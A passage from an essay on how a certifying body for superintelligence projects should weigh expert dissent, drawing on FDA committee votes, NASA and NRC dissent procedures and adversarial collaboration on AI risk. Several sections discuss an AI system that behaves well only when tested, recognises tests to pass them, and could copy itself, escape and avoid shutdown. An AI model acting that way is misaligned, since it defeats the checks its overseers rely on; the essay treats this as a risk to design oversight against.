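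At another meeting that year, on a warning label for the drug formoterol, a member switched from no to yes after hearing that colleagues who had voted yes shared the member's reservation. The member's opinion of the drug had apparently not changed, but a yes vote now seemed to express it.

Members who vote by pressing a button can't attach conditions. This makes the count clearer, but a member who would approve a lower dose has to choose between yes and no and explain afterwards. A certifying body could avoid this problem by having the panel vote on each condition first, then on the project with the conditions that passed.

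The FDA has sometimes asked advisory committees whether it should delay approval until a trial's results are available. A member who thinks a drug probably works could vote for the delay, yet also vote yes if asked whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the wording of questions about the same kind of decision varied substantially. They left measuring the effect on votes to later research.

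Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, proposed moving away from "gladiator votes" on a single yes-or-no question and towards discussion. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* describes a meeting on opioids that showed the difficulties with this approach. Public Citizen wants the FDA to keep the votes and perhaps hold more of them. I think Public Citizen is right, at least for a certifying body, because an official who has only a day of discussion to go on can find a remark in it to support almost any decision.

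### The switch to simultaneous voting

Until mid-2007, members voted aloud in turn around the table. When the chairman asked Dr Katona to vote first on Vioxx in 1999, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Newham and Midjord (2021) quote this exchange in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, a study of whether members followed earlier voters. The FDA worried that they might, and introduced simultaneous voting in August 2007, at first by a show of hands and later with buttons.

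Unanimous votes then became much less common. The table includes figures from Chan and Markou's *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, which covers medical devices as well as drugs.

| Study | Questions put to a vote | Unanimous when members voted in turn | Unanimous when they voted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa, 2005–2007 | 38 | 45% | Not studied |
| Newham and Midjord, 1996–2014 | 813 | 48% | 29% |
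| Chan and Markou, 1999–2016 | 1,091 | 45% | 26% |

The fall doesn't prove that members had been copying each other. Urfalino and Costa thought that most of the unanimous votes they studied reflected real agreement. The drugs, the members and the questions could also have changed.

Newham and Midjord used a statistical model of 10,466 individual votes to try to separate herding from independent agreement. In the model, each member has a private impression of the drug. Some members vote on that impression alone, while others also consider the votes they have heard. The simultaneous votes show how often members agree when they can't hear each other, and the order of the earlier, sequential votes shows how much hearing other votes increased agreement.

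Newham and Midjord estimate that about half the members took earlier votes into account, but that this changed only about 9% of votes. Guests who had joined for a particular meeting were more easily swayed than regular members. In committees simulated from these estimates, a similar share of changed votes raised the proportion of unanimous results from 28.5% to 42.6%. A committee can therefore look much more united than it is even if very few members have abandoned their own view.

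*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of one device panel, found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at the same time. This seems to be evidence against herding, but the study looked only at meetings where somebody had dissented, so it left out the unanimous votes that complete herding would produce.

Chan and Markou offer another explanation for the fall in unanimity. Members who vote simultaneously can't learn from each other's votes, so they have to find out what the others know during the discussion. After 2007, members asked each other a larger share of the questions and divided the speaking time more equally, and the words in the transcripts covered a wider range of meanings. In their analysis, this broader discussion accounts for just over half of the fall. If they are right, a certifying body should announce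 before the discussion that the vote will be simultaneous, so that members have a reason to question each other.

Committees also seem to have given better advice after the change. Chan and Markou followed drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. Companies later withdrew or discontinued 8.6% of those from before the change over safety or effectiveness, compared with 3.4% of those from after it. Among drugs that went on sale without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, the share that later received one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%. Committees recommended about the same proportion of drugs in both periods, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

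This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. Only 11 drugs left the market in total, so the difference in withdrawals could be due to chance. The change applied to every committee at once, so there was no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules around the same time.

None of these studies tests whether drugs approved after a split vote caused more harm than those approved after a unanimous one. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the FDA follows 97.4% of unanimous recommendations but only 81.8% of those with a smaller majority. It has therefore stopped some of the drugs that divided a committee, and nobody can observe what harm those would have done. This means a certifying body can't use the FDA's record to estimate how much more dangerous a project is when three of twenty experts object.

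### How often the FDA follows the vote

Daval and colleagues examined 409 advisory committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote 88% of the time where they could compare the two. For new drugs, the match rate depends on the cutoff date for counting FDA actions.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had done the same a year later | FDA had done the same by November 2022 |
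|---|---|---|
| For approval | 85% | 97% |
| Against approval | 88% | 67% |

The FDA eventually approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted against, after a median wait of nearly two years. The companies may have produced better evidence by then, so many of these approvals may not have overruled the committee. But the FDA seldom asked the committee to review any new evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs, six of which had lost the first vote. All eight won the second vote and then gained approval.

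*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) reports a similar figure, with the agency following 84% of recommendations in full and another 10% in part. Daval and colleagues warn that high agreement doesn't prove that the advisers have much influence. The committee may persuade the agency, but its members may also predict what the agency was going to do anyway, or the agency may arrange the meeting to get the answer it wants.

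Following a committee's recommendations is useful only if they tend to be right. Nobody can observe this directly, so Canen and Iaryczower estimated it with a model of how members learn during a meeting. Seven of the fifteen committees they studied had a better than 80% chance of giving the right recommendation, but four had a less than even chance. Each of those four was very good at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, and poor at the other. This was mainly because of how members weighed approving a bad product against rejecting a good one, not because they lacked information.

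In the same model, most committees behaved as though everyone had to agree before the discussion could stop, which made it hard to silence a dissenter. Cutting the time for discussion usually made the recommendations much worse. A certifying body could likewise let A keep the discussion open but not veto the result, provided it also set a final deadline.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known departure from a committee's advice concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. It removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because early results suggested they would fail. When it analysed more of the data, it found that a high dose had slowed patients' decline slightly in one trial but not in the other.

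In November 2020 the FDA put the case to its committee in a briefing document written jointly with Biogen. The document was largely favourable, but an FDA statistician disagreed in an attached review. The FDA asked the committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds, using accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes something that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The agency accepted that the trials left doubt about whether aducanumab helped people, but argued that removing amyloid probably would help them. Patients had few other treatments, and Biogen would have to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

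According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the FDA doesn't usually explain why it has approved a drug after a negative vote, and aducanumab was an exception. The explanation didn't satisfy the agency's critics, partly because it relied on an argument the committee had never voted on. The agency now used amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit to patients, though officials had said at the meeting that they were not doing so.

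Three committee members resigned within days. One was Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked with Daval on the study of committee votes and so had a personal stake in the subject. Critics doubted that removing amyloid would help patients, and were concerned that about 40% of those on the high dose showed swelling or bleeding on brain scans. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage mostly to patients in trials. That December, a congressional inquiry reported that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities" and criticised the agency's unusually close work with Biogen. The FDA defended its decision and said it needed frequent contact with companies to do its job.

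Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab. It said it wanted to spend the money on other treatments and that the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. It also ended the confirmatory trial, so nobody found out whether the committee had been right about the drug. The FDA's argument about amyloid looks somewhat better today than it did in 2021, because two similar drugs have since modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. Committees voted unanimously in favour of both.

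A duty to explain would therefore not have been enough in this case. A certifying body should also have to consult its panel again before relying on an argument or evidence the panel has not considered. Suppose the panel voted against a project because its tests were unconvincing, and officials then decided that the physical controls made the tests unnecessary. The officials might be right, but the panel should have a chance to examine the controls first.

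### Fewer meetings and chosen panels

An agency can also avoid an unfavorable vote by not convening the committee. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, according to Daval and colleagues. An earlier study they cite found that committees reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021.

In April 2025 the FDA's new commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency would keep employees of drug companies off the committees wherever the law allowed. Industry representatives had no vote, so this could affect the discussions but not the vote counts. In July the agency held panels on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone treatment for menopause, and chose their members outside its usual committee process. Critics complained that it had mostly picked people who already shared one view. In September George Tidmarsh,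 then the FDA's head of drug regulation, said he wanted to move away from committees on individual drugs, partly because the agency had begun to publish its letters refusing approval.

Those letters are useful, but they can't replace a committee because they contain only the agency's reasons. A certifying body's founding law should require a panel vote on every application, so that officials can't skip the vote when they expect the panel to disagree with them.

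The law should also require officials to explain in writing any decision that departs from the vote, in either direction. If 17 of the 20 experts voted to certify the example project and officials refused, they would have to say whether A's argument had persuaded them or whether they considered even the majority's 0.1% risk too high. The developer could answer A's argument with a better experiment, but if officials objected to the 0.1% risk itself, an experiment that only confirmed that figure would not satisfy them.

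## How nuclear and space agencies hear a dissenter's appeal

A vote records only the opinions of voting members, based on what they know at the time. Suppose an engineer on the certifying body's staff ran the experiment with twenty secretly trained models. After the panel has voted, she notices that the two models the developer's checks missed were also the two most capable. If the checks missed two models at random, the chance that they would be the two most capable is one in 190. The system under review is far more capable than any of the twenty, so this pattern makes A's objection more worrying. But the engineer has no vote, and her manager thinks the pattern is a coincidence and wants to close the case.

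A dissenting expert needs a way to reach someone who can reopen the decision. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, both have written procedures for this.

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's procedure grew out of two accidents. The shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its boosters. NASA had held its formal flight readiness review on 15 January, before anyone knew how cold the launch day would be. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C). The company advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but its managers then reversed that advice over the engineers' continued objections.

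The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who decided to launch did not know about the original advice against launching or the engineers' continued opposition. It thought they would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. Stanley Reinartz, a project manager, confirmed to the commission that he decided not to take the matter to the next level. The commission also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference with Thiokol.

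In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) called this an inverted burden of proof, since an organisation doing something so dangerous should have to prove that it is safe. Managers also shortened a 40-minute damage briefing to three minutes for the team running the mission. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first glimmer of a problem, but the board found this wasn't true in practice.

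The Challenger engineers' evidence never reached the people in charge, and the Columbia engineers couldn't get the evidence they needed. An appeal procedure therefore has to get objections to the people in charge and let a dissenter ask for a test or measurement.

### NASA's formal dissent

After the Columbia accident, NASA gave its engineering and safety staff chains of command separate from those of project managers. These chains also have separate funding, because the board that investigated the accident wanted technical judgments to come from people with no responsibility for a programme's schedule or cost (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, 2023).

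In its governance handbook, NASA (2020) gives a team member three choices about a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The second choice keeps minor disagreements out of the procedure. NASA's training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), give "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" as an example of a remark that doesn't count as a dissent.

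A formal dissent goes through these steps:

1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to go on record.
2. Both sides write a joint memo setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends.
3. They present it together to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice.
4. The manager's written decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's record.
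5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal one level at a time, as far as the head of NASA.

The joint memo is the part most worth copying. The engineer and her manager would have to agree in writing that the checks had missed the two most capable models, and they could then dispute only whether this was a coincidence. A second level of management is also told, so one person in Reinartz's position could no longer keep the objection from going further.

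NASA requires dissenters to give a clear rationale and excludes "vague or unyielding opposition". This rule would stop B from appealing against every project on the same general grounds. It would also shut out unease that an expert can't yet explain, so a certifying body would need another way to collect it.

Hyde and colleagues use the word "churn" for disagreements that drag on because nobody files a dissent, or because someone delays a decision by threatening to file one. With a formal procedure, managers can fairly respond in both cases that the dissenter should file and get an answer.

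According to the 2007 slides, a project manager could proceed "at risk" while an appeal was pending, although NASA's safety chief could suspend work in extreme cases. Proceeding may be sensible when engineers can undo the work later, but a certifying body should not let a developer start training a superintelligence while an appeal is undecided.

### Discovery's launch in 2006

NASA's two most senior technical officials used their right to dissent in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's STS-121 mission. NASA had removed some of the foam from the fuel tank since the Columbia accident, but it had not found a better design for the ice-frost ramps, small pieces of foam covering more than 30 brackets. Engineers classified the ramps as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that if NASA flew the design about 100 times, falling foam would probably cause catastrophic damage on one flight.

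About 20 senior officials voted at the flight readiness review for STS-121, and two said no, as Kestenbaum (2006) reported on NPR. The two were Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a group of propulsion engineers who also called the risk unacceptable. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to fly anyway.

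Both men crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the official certificate and wrote that they were "no go" (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). They added that they did not intend to appeal. They thought the foam threatened the shuttle but not the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. O'Connor told reporters that he had voted no to make sure the decision went to the highest level (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). Griffin had attended the review and accepted the risk there, so they had nobody left at NASA to appeal to.

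This was a great improvement on Challenger, because the person who made the decision knew who objected and why. But the dissenters gave way only because the crew had a refuge, and it might not have saved them, because the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps. O'Connor agreed that launching it would be a tough call. If a superintelligence escaped human control, people might have no refuge.

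Griffin was also responsible for the schedule. The shuttles were due to retire in 2010, and he wanted to finish building the space station first. He defended taking risks to meet that date as "what you pay us for as taxpayers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Chief Betting on Safe Shuttle Liftoff*. He was open about this and may have been right, but the final decision on the foam was made by someone with a stake in the schedule.

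Discovery came home safely that July, but that is very little evidence about whether Scolese and O'Connor were right. If "probable" meant an even chance of disaster over 100 flights, the risk on any one flight was about 0.7%, so Discovery would very likely have returned safely even if both men were right. Over the 17 or so flights that NASA still planned, the risk would have added up to about 11%.

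The same reasoning applies to A, who puts the risk at 30%. Suppose the certifying body thinks there is a 5% chance that A is right, certifies the project, and nothing goes wrong. Because A also gave the project a 70% chance of ending well, the good outcome should lower the body's estimate that A is right only to about 3.6%. The body shouldn't treat A's argument as refuted when the next developer applies.

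### Starliner and the Artemis II heat shield

In 2024 NASA took the more cautious side. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station that June, but it leaked helium and several of its thrusters failed on the way in. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA could not rule out further thruster failures, so in August it decided to send Starliner back empty. Bill Nelson, the administrator, cited the loss of two shuttles when he explained the decision. The capsule landed safely in September, but this doesn't show that Boeing was right, just as Discovery's safe return didn't show that Griffin was right.

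A bad process can still produce the right decision. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's administrator, said that disagreements over how to bring the crew home had descended into unprofessional conduct. He also said that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

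NASA's next dispute was about Orion, its capsule for missions to the Moon. During an uncrewed flight in 2022, Orion's heat shield unexpectedly lost chunks of charred material. According to NASA, engineers took about 200 samples from the shield and concluded that pressure from trapped gas had cracked the material. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* attributes the damage largely to the capsule's route home, in which it dipped into the atmosphere and rose again before its final descent. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) reported that engineers were considering a new design or a new route. For Artemis II, the first Orion flight with a crew, NASA kept the shield and changed the route.

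Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, argued publicly that NASA didn't understand the problem well enough to risk a crew. He no longer worked at NASA, so he couldn't file a formal dissent. In January 2026 Isaacman invited him and Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, to review the evidence with NASA's engineers while reporters watched. Olivas supported the flight, but Camarda remained opposed.

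Artemis II splashed down on 10 April after nearly ten days in space (Gioino, 2026, *‘It’s 13 minutes of things that have to go right’*). Gizmodo's *So How Did Artemis 2’s Heat Shield Hold Up?* quotes NASA's initial finding that the shield "performed as expected", and NASA (2026) described the loss of charred material as minimal.

This is better evidence than Discovery's safe return, because engineers could inspect the shield for the damage they had been arguing about. NASA had predicted that the new route would reduce that damage, so the result supports NASA's explanation and weakens Camarda's case. One flight still can't show how reliable the shield is, since a shield with a 5% chance of failing on each flight would have a 95% chance of surviving the first.

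Camarda got his meeting only because Isaacman chose to grant it. A certifying body's founding law could give outsiders a right to such a meeting if they had raised a significant objection and a review editor agreed that the reply had not answered it.

### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The NRC expects its staff and contractors to discuss disagreements with their supervisors first. If that fails, they can use one of two formal procedures, depending on whether the agency has made a decision.

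While a document is still under review, an employee can file a non-concurrence, a written objection that the official who will sign the document has to respond to. For example, when staff proposed changes to reactor inspections, they told the commissioners about a colleague's non-concurrence on how to screen out minor findings (NRC).

Once the NRC has taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. Traditionally, a panel of three reviews it, including one member chosen from names the dissenter suggests. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides, and the dissenter can appeal to the agency's executive director. The agency publishes a summary of the outcome and can release the whole file if the dissenter wants it to.

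Michael Peck used both procedures. He was the NRC's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, until 2012. Scientists had found a new fault close to the plant in 2008, and the owner later calculated that nearby faults could produce stronger shaking than the earthquake used in the plant's original design. Peck argued that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed that they met the terms of their licence. After his non-concurrence failed, he filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013, while teaching at the NRC's training centre in Tennessee.

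The NRC replied that engineers had already analysed the plant for stronger shaking from another fault, the Hosgri. Peck thought that this analysis used less cautious methods and did not satisfy the licence. The executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014. The two sides largely agreed about how hard the ground might shake but disagreed about which test the plant had to pass. The reactors kept running for the 14 months it took to reach a decision, so if Peck had been right about the danger, the decision could have come too late.

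It is hard to tell how often such appeals succeed. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of dissent procedures at federal agencies, found few public cases in which dissent had led to change. This may be because most dissenters are wrong or because agencies rarely listen. The public cases also leave out any dispute in which a manager gave way early to avoid a formal filing.

Some staff never file a dissent. An internal NRC study in 2018 found that employees feared reprisals for raising differing views. After an audit in 2000, the agency tried to give past dissenters credit by having a panel review old cases for people who had contributed significantly to safety without adequate recognition. A certifying body should hold such reviews regularly.

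### Faster appeals since 2025

The NRC has since come under pressure to decide more quickly. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law, required it to keep the delay from each dissent in proportion to the issue's safety significance, and a presidential order in May 2025 required faster licensing. That October, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) called for quicker decisions on dissents and ways to settle them without escalation. In March 2026, the NRC announced new targets, which *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) compares with the old ones.

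| Procedure | Before, in business days | New target, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 on past record | 11–15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 as a target, not always met | 11–21 |

Some of the ways the NRC saves time are sensible. Staff who handle a dissent now work on nothing else until they finish, and they first check whether the agency has already answered the same point. The NRC can spare the staff because it has at most about ten cases a year. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days. Mike King, the executive director, says that reviews will be just as thorough, but two cases are too few to show that.

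The NRC also uses a new screening tool to rank each dissent by its safety significance and decide how much effort it deserves. This could go wrong if the ranking relies on the view the dissenter disputes. The majority on the example panel would call A's objection minor because they think the risk is 0.1%. A certifying body should instead rank an objection by what the consequences would be if it were correct, which is the test it already uses for its register.

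Three or four weeks is long enough to reread a file but probably not to train and test another set of models. The body could set one deadline of a few days for deciding whether the project must stop, and a later one for any experiment the appeal needs. It should fix the second deadline in advance too, because otherwise it could in effect refuse the appeal by delaying it.

### Who should decide the appeal

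The board that investigated the Columbia shuttle accident praised the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In that programme, the managers responsible for cost and schedule did not control the technical requirements and could not waive them. The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no deadlines or budgets of its own to protect. The launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, although the rockets and payloads may also have differed.

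At NASA, the final appeal goes to the administrator, who answers to the president and Congress for the schedule. An official in that position can't agree with the dissenter without admitting that their own plan should slip. They may also consider whether the programme can accept a delay, when the dissenter asked whether the machine was safe.

A certifying body can be pressed to meet a schedule even though it builds nothing. The NRC doesn't build reactors either, and the president has ordered it to work faster. A minister who had promised a superintelligence by a certain date could put the same pressure on a certifying body, as could fear of a foreign rival.

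Delay has drawbacks, but the limit on risk can already account for them, so an appeal doesn't need to consider them again. I would therefore send appeals to a few specialists outside the body's management, with fixed terms and no role in the original decision. They would answer only the technical question, such as whether the engineer's discovery about the two models changes the estimate of risk. Optimists should have the same right of appeal, so that C or the developer could challenge a condition based on a mistake.

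In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to launch a shuttle, so the office could stop any flight. Giving a certifying body's appeal specialists a permanent key would bring back the problems of a lone veto. The body could instead let them suspend a certificate for a limited time and send new evidence back to the panel for another vote.

Even a good appeal procedure works only if people use it, and a lack of appeals may only mean that people are afraid. Leaders of the Navy's reactor programme told managers to examine a decision critically themselves if nobody offered a minority opinion. The head of a certifying body should do the same before signing a certificate that nobody has challenged.

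## What a dissent should change in the verdict

If an expert still thinks the project is too dangerous after the certifying body has answered the objection and heard an appeal, the body can certify the project anyway and give its reasons, add conditions, order a test, call a second panel, or refuse certification. The right choice depends mainly on what the dissent is about.

| Remedy | Dissent it fits |
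|---|---|
| Certify and give reasons | The risk stays within the limit even after allowing for the chance that the dissenter is right |
| Add conditions | The dissenter describes a route to disaster that a control could block |
| Order a test | The dispute turns on a fact that an experiment could settle |
| Call a second panel | The dissenter shows that the panel lacked a skill or shared a bias |
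| Refuse | The objection is serious, and no available test or condition would reduce the risk enough |

The body need only answer B's dissent with reasons, provided it has already allowed for B's general argument in its starting estimate for every project. It should drop any condition that C can show doesn't lower the risk.

A condition has to greatly reduce the risk if the dissenter is right. With a 5% chance that A is right and a 30% risk if so, the total risk is about 1.6%. To bring the total under the 0.2% that governments accept in the example, a condition would have to cut the 30% to about 2%. Monthly reports to the body wouldn't do that, but physically isolating the system from the outside world might.

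A second panel is useful only if its members differ from those of the first in training, employer or method. The body should also convene it only once. If each panel had a 10% chance of wrongly certifying an unsafe project, a developer who could try three independent panels would have a 27% chance of getting that project certified.

When the body refuses, it should name the evidence that would change its decision, so that the developer knows what to work on.

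### Testing A's objection

A's dissent should lead to a test, because A has described a specific fault: behaving well only during tests. The developer's checks caught 90% of the models secretly trained to have this fault. Suppose the checks also wrongly flag 10% of harmless models. The full system doesn't exist yet, so the developer would have to run the checks on an early, weaker version.

If A has a 5% chance of being right, the odds that A is right are 1 to 19. A pass is nine times as likely if A is wrong (90%) as if A is right (10%), so each pass divides those odds by nine. One pass makes them 1 to 171, and a second, independent pass makes them 1 to 1,539.

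| Test results | Chance that A is right | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 1.6% |
| One pass | 0.58% | 0.27% |
| Two passes | 0.065% | 0.12% |
| One pass and one fail | 5% | 1.6% |
| One fail | 32% | 9.7% |

The body can certify only if the chance that A is right is below about 0.33%. That takes two passes. But even if A is wrong, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two tests raises a false alarm. The developer would then want to try again, which is reasonable as long as the body counts every result. A developer who could discard failures would eventually get two passes for any system.

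These figures depend on the 90% detection rate, which comes from only twenty models. The experiment can't rule out that the checks miss 28% of faulty models. If they do, two passes leave a 0.5% chance that A is right, and the developer needs a third pass. The engineer found that the checks missed the two most capable models, which makes a high miss rate more plausible for a more capable system.

The two tests may also miss the same faults. If the second test misses every fault that the first one missed, the second pass adds little, and the chance that A is right stays at about 0.6%. The chance falls below 0.33% only if the second test catches at least about half of the faults that the first one missed.

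A's argument raises a worse problem, which is that a faulty system might recognise these tests too. If it did, it would pass as often as a safe system. Suppose there is an even chance of this if A is right. Then no number of passes could lower the chance that A is right below about 2.6%. To get under the limit, the body would have to believe that a faulty system had less than about a 6% chance of recognising the tests.

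The second test should therefore be one a system can't pass just by behaving well, such as an examination of its internal workings. The body could also hire people to attack the physical controls as a hostile system might. This could show that the danger would be much smaller than it seemed even if A was right, though it wouldn't show whether A was right.

### Agreeing beforehand on what would change minds

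A and the majority could still argue about what a result means, so they should settle that before the test. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes adversarial collaboration as a method in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. Often a neutral umpire makes each side show that it can describe the other's view fairly. The two sides then agree on which results would move each towards the other's view.

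The umpire can check whether the promised changes of mind are consistent. A person's estimate before a test should equal the average of their possible estimates afterwards, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If A thinks a pass and a fail are equally likely and would lower their estimate from 30% to 10% after a pass, they should raise it to 50% after a fail. A majority member whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance that the test will raise it to 1%.

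Adversarial collaborations seldom change anyone's mind completely. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them and found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

A joint test may also fail to address the main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to one that is peripheral to all of them. A and the developer could easily agree to test something harmless that neither of them cares much about.

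### The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment

The most thorough attempt to apply the method to AI risk is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, which FRI published in March 2024. The study ran in April and May 2023 and brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped choose the concerned group.

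The participants debated online for eight weeks and held fortnightly video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change those estimates. The organisers chose a few dozen of about 250 ideas for forecasting.

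| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments were responding to AI.

The question whose answer would do most to bring opponents together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median sceptic put the chance at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. A typical pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would narrow that gap by only 1.2 points on average. Most of the narrowing would come from the concerned side becoming slightly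 less worried if the answer was no.

Many other questions mattered to only one side. A theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI with human values would cut the concerned group's median from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' unchanged. For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Whether the US government would require tests before companies released AI systems made no difference to the median member of either group.

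The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the deadlock. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed podcast interviews with prominent people on both sides, also concluded that the dispute is mostly about causes and predictions, not morals.

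In the online discussion of *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one reader suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because there are no historical examples to draw on. Another replied that this was probably right, but that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. Both points have some force, and a certifying body would be unwise to treat an argument as refuted because sceptics weren't persuaded by it.

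The study was small, and its participants were forecasting the rest of the century. A dispute about one project should be easier to test. But if eight weeks of effort changed the participants' views this little, the body can't delay its verdict until A and the majority agree. It can still use the procedure to find out which test to order.

### What has resolved since

Most of the study's questions run until 2030. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 is relevant to the METR question but doesn't settle it, because that question also requires that models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. It could resolve yes early, but it can't resolve no before the deadline, so the result most likely to narrow the gap is still years away.

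Another question was whether AI would forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters by 2030. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still outperform individual AI systems in one ongoing comparison, and casts doubt on papers that claim AI has caught up.

More is known about the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The experts did better on AI. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, they gave an average probability of 24.6% to advances that later happened, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

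Both groups therefore underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to discount sceptical forecasts that depend on slow progress, but it doesn't show that fast progress leads to catastrophe. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute hopes that the answers due by 2030 will show whether people who forecast accurately five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risks.

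### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested an institution for scientific judgment, later known as the science court, in which judges would settle technical disputes that the opponents couldn't settle themselves. Garfield's *Contemplating a Science Court* describes the worry behind the proposal, which was that elected officials lack the expertise to weigh complex technical data.

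In a science court, advocates for each side would list their factual claims and cross-examine each other on those in dispute. Judges who were scientists from neighbouring fields would rule on what was known and unknown but recommend no policy, and their findings would stand only until new evidence appeared. A presidential task force took up the idea, and *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1976) proposed testing it.

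The court was rarely tried, partly because people doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the policy. Hurwitz and Kantrowitz exchanged letters about this in Physics Today in 1976. Hurwitz insisted that citizens must decide major public questions and that facts only partly settle them. Kantrowitz agreed that the court had to avoid "value-laden statements" and thought that its influence would otherwise "be destroyed".

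The two sides also had to agree on what the court would decide. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota proposed such a court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the farmers who opposed the line and the companies building it couldn't agree on the court's scope, and the court never met.

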